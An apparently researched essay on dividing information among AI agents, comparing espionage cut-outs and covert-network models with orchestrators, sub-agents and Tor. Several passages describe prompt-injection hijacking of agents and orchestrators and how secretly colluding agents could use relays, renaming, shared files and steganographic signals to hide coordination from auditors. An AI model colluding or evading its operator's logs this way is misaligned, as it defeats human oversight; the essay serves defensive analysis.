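# Compartmentalising information among AI instances: what capturing or probing one reveals about the others

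## What a cut-out is, and what counts as an AI instance

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each member of an organisation holds only what their own work requires. Armies, intelligence services and underground movements use it to limit what they lose when an opponent captures or turns one of their people. The same problem arises in the AI systems developers now build, in which many agents split up a task and send each other messages. Someone who takes over, questions or inspects one agent may learn a great deal about the others or almost nothing, depending on how the developer has divided the information. The division may also affect whether the agents can conspire, or go wrong together.

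### Cut-outs, cells and need-to-know

The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines compartmentalisation as limiting access to information to people who have a "need-to-know". This means a person's task has to require the information; seniority or a security clearance is not enough by itself. Alexander Orlov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected, explained that most of the agents in an operation should never meet or learn each other's addresses, because they cannot divulge what they do not know.

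The basic unit of an organisation that follows this rule is the cell, a small group whose members know little or nothing about anyone outside it. In a cell that carries out attacks, members usually have to work side by side, so one arrest can expose them all. In a cell that gathers intelligence, members may know only the cell leader.

A cut-out connects people or cells that should not know each other. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* describes it as a mechanism or person that creates a compartment between the members of an operation, so that they can pass material or messages securely. A hollow tree where one spy leaves a roll of film for another does the same job as a courier, but it cannot be interrogated.

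Suppose a ministry clerk (the source) copies documents, a bookseller (the cut-out) keeps the parcels behind the counter, and an intelligence officer (the destination) collects them. Police who arrest the clerk can learn about the bookseller but not the officer. Police who arrest the officer can also learn about the bookseller, as well as anything the documents show about who could have copied them. If they arrest the bookseller, both of the others are in danger, because the cut-out only protects the two ends from exposure through each other.

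Careful spies therefore also limit what the bookseller knows. If he knows the clerk only as a customer who leaves a parcel on certain days, he can describe the clerk's face but can't give a name or address. Adding a second intermediary also helps, because then no one person between the two ends knows both of them. How many people one arrest exposes depends on who knows whom across the whole network.

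The arrangement also protects against surveillance. If the clerk and the officer never meet, police who follow either of them will never see the two together. A cut-out between AI agents can limit what any one agent could reveal without protecting against surveillance, because a company that runs agents can often record every message between them.

### What an instance holds and what it shares

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities and habits come from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Every copy has the same weights, and anyone who holds them can start as many copies as the hardware allows. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, points out that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies.

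An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is the text the model can read while it works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* includes system instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and message history in the context. Everything an instance can report about its particular situation comes from this text or from what a tool can fetch. The weights supply general knowledge from training, which every other copy has too.

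Contexts have a limited size, so developers give the model a memory in the form of notes that it writes to storage outside the context and reads back later. They also use compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. A captor who reads the context after compaction finds only the summary, although the full conversation may survive in the operator's logs.

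An agent is an instance with a role, tools and a task. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that work on connected tasks, and its topology is the graph of which agents send messages to which. Often one agent, or an ordinary program, acts as an orchestrator, which hands out tasks and collects the results. In one design that Anthropic describes, each sub-agent starts with a clean context, may work through tens of thousands of tokens (fragments of words), and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Anthropic recommends this because models lose focus in long contexts, not for secrecy. The result still looks much like a set of cells, because the sub-agents have not seen each other's work and the orchestrator, like a cell leader, has a summary from each.

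| Item | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every instance of the same model |
| System instructions | Often every instance in the same role; the operator can vary them |
| Context | One instance, unless someone copies it |
| Memory | One agent or many, depending on the permissions that the operator sets |
| Messages | The sender, the recipient and any log |
| Activations (the model's intermediate calculations) | One instance, while it processes its context |

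The boundary around an AI instance is less obvious than that around a person. A single conversation can run on many chips in several data centres, so an instance is not a machine. Copying raises a further difficulty, which *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses as a problem for law: a developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with the system instructions, or the entire conversation so far. A fresh copy of the weights starts with no information about other instances, but a copy of the conversation contains every name, password and message up to the moment of copying, so a captor can read them from either the original or the copy.

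Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals, so a swarm of instances with one coherent set of goals might be a single agent. That may well be the right unit for assigning liability, but the context is a more useful boundary for working out what a capture exposes, because it determines what the captor can read.

### Capture, questioning and reading activations

Capture means gaining control of an instance, so that the captor can read its context and records and send messages in its name. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating AI incidents, calls a similar level of access grey-box access, which includes logs, prompts, document stores and traces of the agent's actions, but not the weights. A company that deploys another firm's model typically has all of this access, while an intruder may get only some of it.

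Capturing an instance yields more than arresting a spy in one respect, because the captor can read the instance's context directly, whereas a prisoner can forget, lie or hold out. The captor also gains the agent's tools. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that if the agent has permission to use a database or a file system, an attacker can make it extract confidential data from there. The grey-box list also includes the orchestration configuration, the settings that determine how the agents fit together, which can amount to a map of the whole network. An agent seldom needs this map in its own context, but a captor who reaches the server that stores it doesn't need to trace the network from one cut-out to the next.

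Questioning means learning about the system only from an agent's replies to inputs. It needs black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, outside parties often have only this access, and only at the developer's discretion. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the results vary with the techniques used to draw out answers.

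Compartments make the answers even harder to interpret. An agent that denies contact with other agents may be concealing it or may have no trace of it in its context, and its reply can read the same either way. The agents may also be gone before anyone can question them. Arbel and colleagues imagine federal agents who arrive three months after an unlawful intrusion, when the small AI agents that took part no longer exist. An operator could restart the conversation only if they had saved its context.

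The remaining method is to examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while turning its context into the next piece of text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to read some property from these numbers, for instance whether the model is processing a statement as true or false. The probe does not depend on the agent's willingness to answer, but it does need access to the model's internals. The usual labels for levels of access are unreliable, so it is safer to ask which numbers an investigator can read. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* places limited access to activations under grey-box, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* excludes all model internals from that level.

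Anyone who has both the weights and a saved context can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again, even if the original instance is no longer running. Few parties have both. A firm that rents a model has its transcripts but not the weights, while the developer, which has the weights, may lack the customer's memory stores and the configuration that links the agents.

### Two users of the same structure

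An operator, the company or person who runs the agents, may separate them to contain a compromise. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent that reads web pages, the attacker gets only what that agent's task required. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) compares this directly with the way intelligence agencies limit the damage from compromised individuals. He describes a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts, another checks the draft against the sources, and a third, the Critic, judges the argument without access to the sources. The software withholds the sources from the Critic instead of relying on an instruction to ignore them.

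Waites argues that such a barrier is firmer than its human equivalents, because a human reviewer can always break the rules. This is true of the path that the software closes, but less clearly true of the information itself, because the Critic reads the draft, which can contain passages that the drafting agent copied from the sources.

Operators may also divide agents to hinder collusion, in which case they cannot assume the agents are loyal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests giving agents different and only partly overlapping views of their environment, delaying or aggregating their feedback, and changing the names under which they meet. The same reasoning applies to price-fixing cartels, which hold together only if their members can tell who is cheating. When each member sees different data, the others cannot easily tell whether its surprising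 move is a betrayal or a sensible response to something they have not seen, so the cartel struggles to punish anyone.

Agents that already collude could use the same structure against their operator. In secret collusion, agents pursue a shared goal that their operator did not approve and hide their coordination. Suppose one agent relays requests between two others, whose contexts contain only the relay's messages. An auditor who reads the context at one end finds the relay and some ordinary-looking messages, but can't identify the agent at the other end. Changing the agents' names can make this worse. It stops agents from recognising a former partner, but it also stops the auditor from tracing two messages to one sender unless the operator has kept the key to the names.

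The two uses differ in who knows how the agents are connected. An operator can hide the agents from each other and still keep a complete log of the channels between them. In a covert network, the operator lacks that knowledge. An operator who partitions agents and keeps no records gives any colluders among them cover they would otherwise have had to create themselves.

### Three routes to coordinated failure

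Coordinated failure means several agents go wrong together. For example, three agents might each check an invoice before a company pays it, and all three might approve a fraudulent one.

They may have done so by agreement. Hammond and colleagues say collusion generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. They report the usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they do not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, describes tacit collusion as agents converging by observing each other's actions. It adds steganographic collusion, in which agents signal covertly through channels that escape detection. The framework also notes that agents can influence each other through a shared environment, as when one changes a file and another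 reacts to the change. Blocking direct messages between the three checkers would leave that channel open.

Contagion can happen without any agreement among the instances. An attacker who has reached one checker may use it to tell the other two that the supplier is genuine, and they then do their work faithfully on false information. It can also happen without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues include ordinary errors that grow as they pass from agent to agent, as in the game of telephone, and note that instructions and goals can become distorted in the same way as facts.

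Alternatively, the three checkers may have exchanged nothing, and the invoice may exploit a weakness they all share because they run on the same weights. This is a common-cause failure. Two spies who have never met but use the same broken cipher are exposed in the same way. AI agents commonly share underlying models. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use, and the three roles that Waites carefully separates all ran on a single model family.

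The company sees three approvals in every case. Decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so joint behaviour alone does not prove a conspiracy. But the remedy depends on which route the failure took. Partitioning removes or narrows the channels between agents, so it clearly bears on agreement and contagion, provided that it covers shared files as well as messages, but a common cause needs no channel. The question is which of these routes partitioning blocks, and how much it hides from the operator.

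## How a cut-out limits the damage when one member is captured

The number of members one capture exposes is easy to count in a small network, and it is the same whether an operator wants to contain a hijacked agent or a covert group wants to survive an arrest. Most of the theory concerns terrorist and criminal groups, so the captors in the examples below are usually police.

### Nine members and one arrest

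Suppose police arrest one member of a nine-person group at random. The captive names all their direct contacts, and the police identify no one else. The group then loses the captive and those contacts.

If the group of nine forms a line, each member knows only their immediate neighbours, as a cut-out does. Counting the person arrested, an arrest at either end exposes two people, and an arrest anywhere else exposes three. The total over all nine possible arrests is 2 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 25, so the average loss is 25/9, or about 2.8 people. If the group forms a star, in which eight members know only the ninth, an arrest at the centre exposes everyone and any other arrest exposes two people. The total is 9 + 8 × 2 = 25, so the average loss is the same as for the line.

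The averages match because the two networks have the same number of links. With *n* members and *m* links, the average loss is 1 + 2*m*/*n*, since an arrest at either end of a link exposes the person at the other end. Connecting nine people takes at least eight links, so no connected group of nine can have an average below about 2.8. But the worst arrest exposes three people in the line and all nine in the star. In a group where everyone knows everyone, any arrest exposes all nine.

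| Network of nine | Links | Average loss | Worst loss | Average steps between two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 8 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Star | 8 | 2.8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Ring | 9 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ring with three cross-links | 12 | 3.7 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Everyone linked | 36 | 9.0 | 9 | 1.0 |

Groups don't all form lines because messages have to pass through more steps (last column), and every extra step takes time and adds a chance that the message will go astray. The ring with cross-links is a good compromise. If the members are numbered 1 to 9 around the ring, the cross-links are 2–6, 3–8 and 5–9. This layout carries messages about as quickly as the star, and no arrest exposes more than four people, but the average arrest exposes almost one more person than in the star.

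Multi-agent systems with an orchestrator are star networks, with the orchestrator at the centre. An attacker who captures a sub-agent can identify the orchestrator and perhaps no other agent, while an attacker who captures the orchestrator can identify every sub-agent. Attackers choose their targets, so an operator should pay more attention to the worst case than to the average.

### When each captive leads to the next

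Police usually arrest the people a captive names. Suppose each of those people breaks with probability *p* and names their own contacts, whom the police arrest in turn.

Start in the middle of a very long line. The first captive names both neighbours. On the left, the police are certain to find the first person. They find the next only if the first breaks, which has probability *p*, and the one after that only if two people break, which has probability *p*². The expected number on that side is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *p*). The right side is the same, so with the original captive the total is:

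Expected number exposed = 1 + 2/(1 − *p*)

This is 5 people when *p* is 0.5 and 21 when *p* is 0.9. A long chain of cut-outs therefore protects a group only if a fair share of them hold out or know too little to be useful.

Once arrests can spread, the nine-member line and star no longer do equally well. Averaged over all nine possible first captives, the line loses 4.1 people at *p* = 0.5 and the star loses 5.9, because anyone arrested in the star either is the person who knows everyone or knows that person. At *p* = 0.9 the line loses 7.4 and the star loses 8.4, so the shape of the network matters less when almost everyone breaks.

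All of this assumes that captives break independently of one another. Suppose instead that the police have a trick that works on every member or on none. In a line of 101 people with *p* = 0.5, an arrest in the middle exposes about 5 people on average if the breaks are independent. If everyone breaks or holds out together, the average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 101, or 52, even though each person is as likely to break as before. Copies of one model may be closer to the second case, since an input that manipulates one may also manipulate the others.

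AI agents cannot hold back the names in their contexts, so *p* is best understood as the chance that an attacker who controls one agent can use it to take over the next. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents reveal the information they hold.

### Secrecy against communication

In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) ask which network best lets a covert group balance staying hidden with getting messages through. They consider only connected networks, so the group cannot split into pieces that never communicate.

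*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* sets out the formulas. That review (2019) defines the communication measure as

*I* = *n*(*n* − 1)/*T*

where *T* is the sum of the shortest distances from every member to every other member. This is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two members, so it equals 1 when everyone is linked. For nine members it is 0.56 in the star and 0.30 in the line.

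The secrecy measure is

*S* = the sum over all members *i* of *α*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

where *α*ᵢ is the chance that member *i* is the one the police find, and *u*ᵢ is the fraction of the network that stays hidden afterwards. The best network is the one with the highest product, *S* × *I*. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, with one imaginary negotiator who cares only about secrecy and another who cares only about communication. A network that fails completely on either measure scores zero.

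In the simplest case the police are equally likely to find anyone, so *α*ᵢ = 1/*n*. Watching a member reveals each of that member's contacts with probability *q*, the link detection probability. A member with *d*ᵢ contacts therefore leaves a fraction

*u*ᵢ = (*n* − 1 − *q d*ᵢ)/*n*

of the network hidden. For nine members, the fully linked network scores (8/9)(1 − *q*) and the star scores 1/2 − *q*/9. The fully linked network is ahead when *q* is small, since extra contacts then speed up communication at little risk. At *q* = 0.25 it scores 0.67 against the star's 0.47. The two are level at exactly *q* = 0.5, and at *q* = 1 the fully linked network scores 0, the line 0.21 and the star 0.39.

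The best network changes from fully linked to star at the same link detection probability, whatever the size of the group. *Terrorist Network* (Nasution and Elfida, 2013) restates the general result that no network beats the fully linked one when this probability is at most one half, and none beats the star when it is at least one half.

It may seem odd that the star should win when detection is most likely, given that one arrest can destroy it. It wins because *S* is an average and the police in this version have no better chance of finding the centre than anyone else. Real investigators are more likely to come across someone with many contacts. The second version of the model allows for this by setting

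*α*ᵢ = (*d*ᵢ + 1)/(2*m* + *n*)

and assuming that the police find all of a captive's contacts. The documentation for *secrecy_graph*, a program that calculates these measures, explains the formula as a random walk. Imagine an investigator who repeatedly moves from one member to a randomly chosen contact, or stays put. The formula gives the share of time that the investigator spends on each member in the long run.

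In the star of nine, the centre now has a 36% chance of being the one the police find, against 8% for each of the others. The star's score falls from 0.39 to 0.28, while the ring with three cross-links scores 0.33. This agrees with Lindelauf and colleagues' general finding that reinforced rings and wheels do best when well-connected members are easier to find.

The evidence that real groups organise themselves this way is mixed. Nasution and Elfida describe the cell behind the Bali bombing as a bomb-making team, a support team and a command team that visited both. The members of the bomb-making team were all linked to one another, as were the members of the support team. This looks like a compromise between speed within each team and secrecy between them. But *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* also covers research on the groups that attacked Madrid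 and five places in South East Asia. Those groups became more densely connected as the attacks approached and did little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. The researchers suggested that groups which feel safe put their effort into the attack, and that rebuilding established relationships takes time and resources. Al-Qaeda, however, loosened its structure after September 2001, when the pressure on it grew.

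*q* is close to 1 whenever a hijacked agent's context lists its correspondents, which gives an operator worried about hijacking a reason to use fewer links. Agents colluding against an operator who has complete logs face a harder problem, because they can only try to hide what their messages mean.

### Who should hold information about whom

A contact can be more dangerous to one person than to the other. If Ann tells Bob where she lives and Bob tells her nothing, Bob's arrest endangers Ann, but hers doesn't endanger him. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) studies which members of a criminal organisation should hold such information, and finds that either a hierarchy or small cells can be the best arrangement.

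In their model, members reveal incriminating facts about themselves because it helps the organisation work. Criminals cannot take each other to court over a broken promise, so Ann has more reason to do her share if Bob knows something that could hurt her. But police who catch Bob also get what he knows about Ann.

In a 2006 working version, Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate the choice with four people, A, B, C and D. The organisation gains 1 for each person about whom someone else holds information, and loses 2 for each person the police detect. The police have a 1/4 chance of detecting A independently, and the same chance of detecting B. The chance is *β* for C and for D, where *β* is at least 1/4.

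If A confides in B, the extra danger is that the police find B without having found A. The expected cost is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, well below the gain of 1, so A and B should confide in each other. C then has two options:

- C can confide in D. The extra cost is 2*β*(1 − *β*), because it matters only if the police find D but would not otherwise have found C.
- C can confide in A or B. The police reach both of them if they find either, which has probability 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. The extra cost is therefore 2 × 7/16 × (1 − *β*), or (7/8)(1 − *β*).

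Confiding in D causes a smaller loss as long as *β* is below 7/16, so the best organisation is two separate pairs, which Baccara and Bar-Isaac call binary cells. Above 7/16, C and D should both confide in the safer pair, which becomes a hub. At *β* = 0.75, for example, confiding in D causes a loss of 0.375, compared with about 0.22 for confiding in the hub.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. When the police are much more likely to find some members than others, the one or two at lowest risk should act as a hub, holding information about those at highest risk. The members at highest risk lose the least by confiding in the hub, because the police would probably have caught them anyway. Members at intermediate risk may do better in separate pairs.

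If an authority watches every member of a group equally, the members may form pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that the authority then does better to ignore one person completely and watch the rest. The ignored person becomes the obvious one to trust, and the group reorganises into a hierarchy that works less well than the pairs did.

They also consider the case where police find members through their crimes, which puts the most active members at the greatest risk. The best organisation can then have a hub that commits no crimes. They compare this with a common account of the Sicilian Mafia, in which a small leadership holds most of the information and stays away from day-to-day crime.

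An operator's agents do not need to threaten each other to cooperate, so the benefit of sharing information among them is the work it makes possible. The advice about where to put that information still applies. An agent that reads web pages from strangers is easy to attack and should hold as little information as possible about the others. It is much less risky for a well-protected orchestrator to hold a lot of information about the web reader.

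Baccara and Bar-Isaac look for the structure that is best for the organisation as a whole. In *Criminal Network Formation and Optimal Detection Policy*, Deng and Sun (2016) instead let each criminal decide whom to work with, and they vary how far one detection spreads. If nine people form a line and each has a 5% chance of direct detection, the person in the middle stays safe with probability 95% if detections do not spread, 86% if they spread one step and 63% if they spread along the whole line.

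Deng and Sun find that a criminal network is at least as dense when detection spreads all the way through it as when it spreads only one step. Suppose C is linked to B, and B to A. If detection spreads all the way, detecting any one of them exposes all three, so C risks nothing more by working with A directly. Likewise, if an attacker who takes over one AI agent can always take over the rest, agents or operators that look only at their own risk would have little reason to keep a cut-out between any two of them.

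A covert group can also use cut-outs to draw attention away from its leaders. Investigators often look for the people with the most contacts, or those who lie on the most paths between others. *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2021) presents a network in which leaders act through a ring of trusted "captains". Every captain is guaranteed to rank above every leader on three standard measures of importance, yet the leaders keep some influence over the whole group. An operator searching logs for the ringleader of colluding agents could find the cut-outs instead.

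### Cut-outs in software

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the mix network in 1981 as a way to hide who was writing to whom by email. A mix is a server that collects messages from many senders, removes a layer of encryption from each, shuffles them and sends them out together. The messages are all the same length and look different once the layer is removed, so an observer cannot easily match those going in with those coming out. A message usually passes through several mixes run by different organisations. As long as one organisation keeps its mix's shuffle secret, the others cannot simply combine their records to trace the message.

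Onion routing, which researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed in the 1990s, is faster. The best-known version is Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers called relays. The sender's software normally picks three relays and wraps the message in a layer of encryption for each.

1. The first relay learns the sender's network address and the identity of the second relay.
2. The second relay learns only the identities of the first and the third.
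3. The third relay learns the identity of the second relay and the destination. It can also read the message, unless the sender has separately encrypted it for the destination.

No single relay receives the addresses of both the sender and the destination. Capturing the middle relay reveals even less than capturing the bookseller in the earlier example, who had met both the clerk and the officer. Relays also discard their temporary keys, so police who seize a relay cannot use it to decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. The sender's own computer is a weaker point, because capturing it can expose the destination and the route it selected.

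Tor relays pass data on almost immediately because people will not wait minutes for a web page, so traffic leaves the network in much the same pattern as it entered. If a computer sends several bursts of data and a website receives bursts of similar size and spacing a moment later, someone watching both ends can link the computer to the website without decrypting anything. Anyone who runs both the first and third relays can do the same.

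If an opponent runs a tenth of the relays and the sender picks relays at random, the opponent holds both ends of about one route in 100. After 100 independently chosen routes, there is a 63% chance that the opponent has held both ends at least once. Tor reduces this risk by keeping the same first relay for a long time. If the opponent doesn't run that relay, the sender avoids this attack however many routes they use.

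Mixes make timing harder to exploit by holding messages back and releasing them in batches. But an observer can still note who was sending each time a particular person received a message. After enough rounds, the observer can identify that person's regular correspondent, because the same sender keeps appearing.

An operator that logs every message among its agents can watch both ends of a chain of relays, so the timing of messages could still expose agents that use the chain to communicate secretly. Relays are far more useful against an attacker who has captured a single agent, because that attacker sees much less of the traffic.

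### One website that led to hundreds

The CIA once gave its informants separate channels, but the informants could still be discovered together. Covert communication over the internet was especially valuable in Iran, a guest on the podcast Darknet Diaries explains, because the United States had no embassy there and officers generally met Iranian informants abroad.

The CIA used ordinary-looking websites about sport, fitness, entertainment and similar subjects for part of that communication. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), in an investigation for Reuters, describe the one that Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer, said he received in 2008. It looked like a Persian-language football news site, but typing a password into the search bar opened a hidden window for exchanging messages with his handlers. Two former CIA officials told Reuters that the agency assigned each site to only one spy,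 so that a capture would not expose the entire network.

That is a sensible compartment, but the CIA had mass-produced the sites. Reuters asked two independent analysts, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Zach Edwards of the firm Victory Medium, to examine Hosseini's site. Anyone who viewed the page's code could see the words "message" and "compose", and the search bar was labelled "password". The CIA had also often bought hosting space in bulk, so many sites had consecutive numerical addresses. Someone who found one site could look for others by checking neighbouring addresses and searching for the same code.

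Schectman and Sharafedin report that Marczak found more than 350 sites with the same messaging system. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022), published on the same day, puts the network at 885 sites and says the researchers identified it from a single site and public records. They attributed it to the CIA with high confidence. The sites were in at least 29 languages and appeared to be for at least 36 countries. Santilli later started from nine sites that Reuters had published and found a few hundred more that he considers extremely likely to belong to the network (*CIA 2010 covert communication websites*). His result supports the claim that outsiders could map the network, although he already knew what to look for.

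The design flaws are well established. Schectman and Sharafedin confirmed the system's existence with four former US officials, and the nature of the failure with three former national security officials. The number of people caught or killed because of the flaws is much less certain. Citizen Lab repeats a 2018 Yahoo News report that Iran and China compromised the system around 2011. According to that report, the compromise led to the deaths of more than two dozen sources in China in 2011 and 2012, and Iran executed some CIA informants and imprisoned others. Citizen Lab's technical work shows how the two governments could have found the sites, but it cannot show which arrests resulted.

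The losses may also have had other causes. Responsible Statecraft's *The CIA's hypocrisy on 'sources and methods'* (2022) notes that some US officials seemed to put much of the blame on Jerry Lee, a CIA officer who betrayed the agency. Schectman and Sharafedin describe other careless practices in Iran, including telling one informant to leave material at a place in Turkey that the CIA knew Iran was watching. Only one of the six former informants they interviewed, Hosseini, said he had used the website system, and they conclude that it probably led to his capture. But Iranian officers arrested him in late 2010, slightly before the date Yahoo News gave for the compromise, so either Iran found the system earlier or something else gave him away.

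The informants had never met and used separate sites, so a map of who knew whom would not have shown the danger. To predict what one discovery could expose, the map would also have needed to include the common code and the blocks of addresses, which linked each informant to all the others. An opponent could exploit those links without making anyone talk.

Giving each informant a different system would have removed the common weakness but taken more resources. Three former officers told Schectman and Sharafedin that the CIA built custom tools for its most valuable informants. The mass-produced sites went to people it had not fully vetted or who had limited access to secrets. One former official described such a person as "not worth the investment of advanced tradecraft".

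## Dividing context, memory and messages among AI agents

AI agents with separate contexts may still share files, tools and logs, and these can link the agents, just as shared code linked the CIA's websites. Most current methods of dividing information are meant to help an operator contain a hijacked agent or protect private data. Agents that collude against their operator are a different problem, which matters most when the operator decides who may see the logs.

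*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation policy in the agents it studied. These agents put the results of successive tool calls into the same context, so a hostile web page from the first step is still there when the agent opens a private document in the third. The paper suggests copying operating systems, which give each program its own memory and let programs exchange data only through defined channels. An agent could likewise handle each tool call in a fresh context that contains only the data for that step.

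### What each partition hides

The simplest partition gives each instance its own context. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents with its Claude models, a main agent can start sub-agents. Each sub-agent receives its own instructions, the request that the main agent writes for it, and the project's instruction file, but not the main agent's conversation, system instructions or tool results. Anything a developer puts in the project's instruction file can reach every agent. A sub-agent also inherits all of the main agent's tools unless the developer lists a smaller set, so it may be able to open files that the main agent left out of the request.

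When a sub-agent returns only a summary, someone who captures the main agent's context can read the sub-agent's conclusions but not the files behind them. The summary can still pass a hostile instruction to the main agent if the sub-agent copies one from a web page.

A developer can also let each agent receive messages only from its direct predecessors. How much this hides depends on what else the agents receive. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave every agent the user's full question along with its predecessors' answers. The last agent in such a chain may never have seen the first agent's answer, but it can describe the whole task. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split up the task itself, so that each worker got only its own part and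 a message from the worker before it. Such a worker is closer to the bookseller who passes parcels between two spies, except that it has to read a message to summarise it, while the bookseller can pass on a parcel unopened.

Notes that agents save for later need their own partition. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give each agent a separate record of past requests and tool results. Common software often separates data much less strictly. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, report that any step in AutoGPT, an early agent program, can read any stored data. In MetaGPT, a framework for software projects, every agent can see the messages that pass between roles.

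The agents may also belong to different companies. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in April 2025, lets one company's agent hand a task to another's. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a way for agents to work together without access to each other's internal state. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the current version, lists what the caller can see:

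- a public card that gives the other agent's name, skills and address, and explains how to log in
- an identifier for the task, and another for the conversation it belongs to
- the state of the task, such as working, completed or failed
- the messages and finished products that the other agent sends back

The remote agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the caller. This protects the company running the remote agent more than the company calling it, since the remote agent reads everything the caller sends. It also means the caller may not know whether the remote agent runs on the same weights as the caller's own agents.

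### One task and four contexts

Suppose a company wants to buy a smaller rival, Harlow Foods. The buyer's managers tell an orchestrator that they will open with an offer of £32 million and go no higher than £40 million. The orchestrator asks one sub-agent to search the web for news about Harlow, another to value the business from its confidential accounts, and a third to draft the offer letter.

| Agent | What its context contains | What its context lacks |
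|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Harlow's name, the search request, the pages it has read | The planned purchase, the accounts, both prices |
| Accounts analyst | The accounts, the request for a valuation, its own calculations | Both prices, the news, the letter |
| Letter writer | The opening offer, the recipient's name, the draft | The £40 million limit, the accounts, the news |
| Orchestrator | The plan, both prices, all three requests and all three results | The web pages and accounts, unless it opened them itself |

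The web reader is the easiest agent to hijack, but an attacker who hijacked it would learn only that someone is interested in Harlow. An attacker who hijacked the letter writer would learn the opening offer, which Harlow is about to receive anyway. Only the orchestrator's context contains the £40 million limit, the number Harlow would most like to know.

This depends on careful requests. If the orchestrator tells the letter writer to offer £32 million "for now, since we can go to £40 million", the letter writer's context also contains the limit. If every sub-agent inherits access to the accounts folder, the web reader's captor can open it. The captor can also send the orchestrator a false summary, for instance that Harlow is about to lose a lawsuit, and the partition doesn't stop the orchestrator from acting on it.

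A different product setting would change who knows whom. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which several instances of its programming tool work as a team. Each has its own context, but any member can read a file listing every member's name and identifier, and can message any of them by name. Capturing one member would therefore expose the whole team. The feature limits what a captor could do with the names, because the software labels messages between members as coming from another instance and not from the user, and one member cannot approve a restricted action on the user's behalf.

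### How orchestrators, shared memory and logs undo the cut-out

An attacker may need only one piece of text to take over an orchestrator, the model that plans the work for a system of agents. Ji and colleagues tested this on IsolateGPT, a defence that calls its orchestrator the hub and puts each tool in a separate compartment with its own model, called a spoke. They planted malicious instructions in a database that the system searched. The attack succeeded in about 3% to 6% of cases when the planted text reached a spoke, depending on the type of harm, and in 43% to 55% when it reached the hub. IsolateGPT had no isolation inside the hub, so the compartments around the tools did little to stop attacks that reached it.

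If the steps are known in advance, an operator can reduce this risk by using an ordinary program to pass work from one agent to the next. Instructions in a message cannot change the program's steps, although an intruder on its server could still read everything that passes through it. This approach is harder to use for tasks that need judgement about what to do next.

Agents can also recombine divided information through messages and shared memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured this with a coordinator and one worker. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. The median task came with 29 private fields but needed only three. They ran the tasks on five models, with a single agent and with the pair, and counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in a channel.

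| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory that the two agents share | 46.7% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final answers, but the private data now appeared in the messages between them. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs, the messages or memory leaked private data while the final answer did not. That is about three-fifths of all the two-agent runs that leaked, so an auditor who reads only final answers would miss most of them. The leak rate for messages ranged from 28% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96% with Mistral Large.

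These figures measure unnecessary sharing inside a system, not theft by outsiders, and they come from older models. They also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In a smaller set that El Yagoubi and colleagues used to test defences, final answers leaked more often (48%) than the internal channels (31%). In another small test, which ran four popular frameworks without any attack, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its simulated attacks, but messages there also leaked in 69% of the runs without an attack, so ordinary over-sharing is the likelier cause. An agent that delegates work tends to pass on everything it has, so anyone who captures the receiving agent gets that information too.

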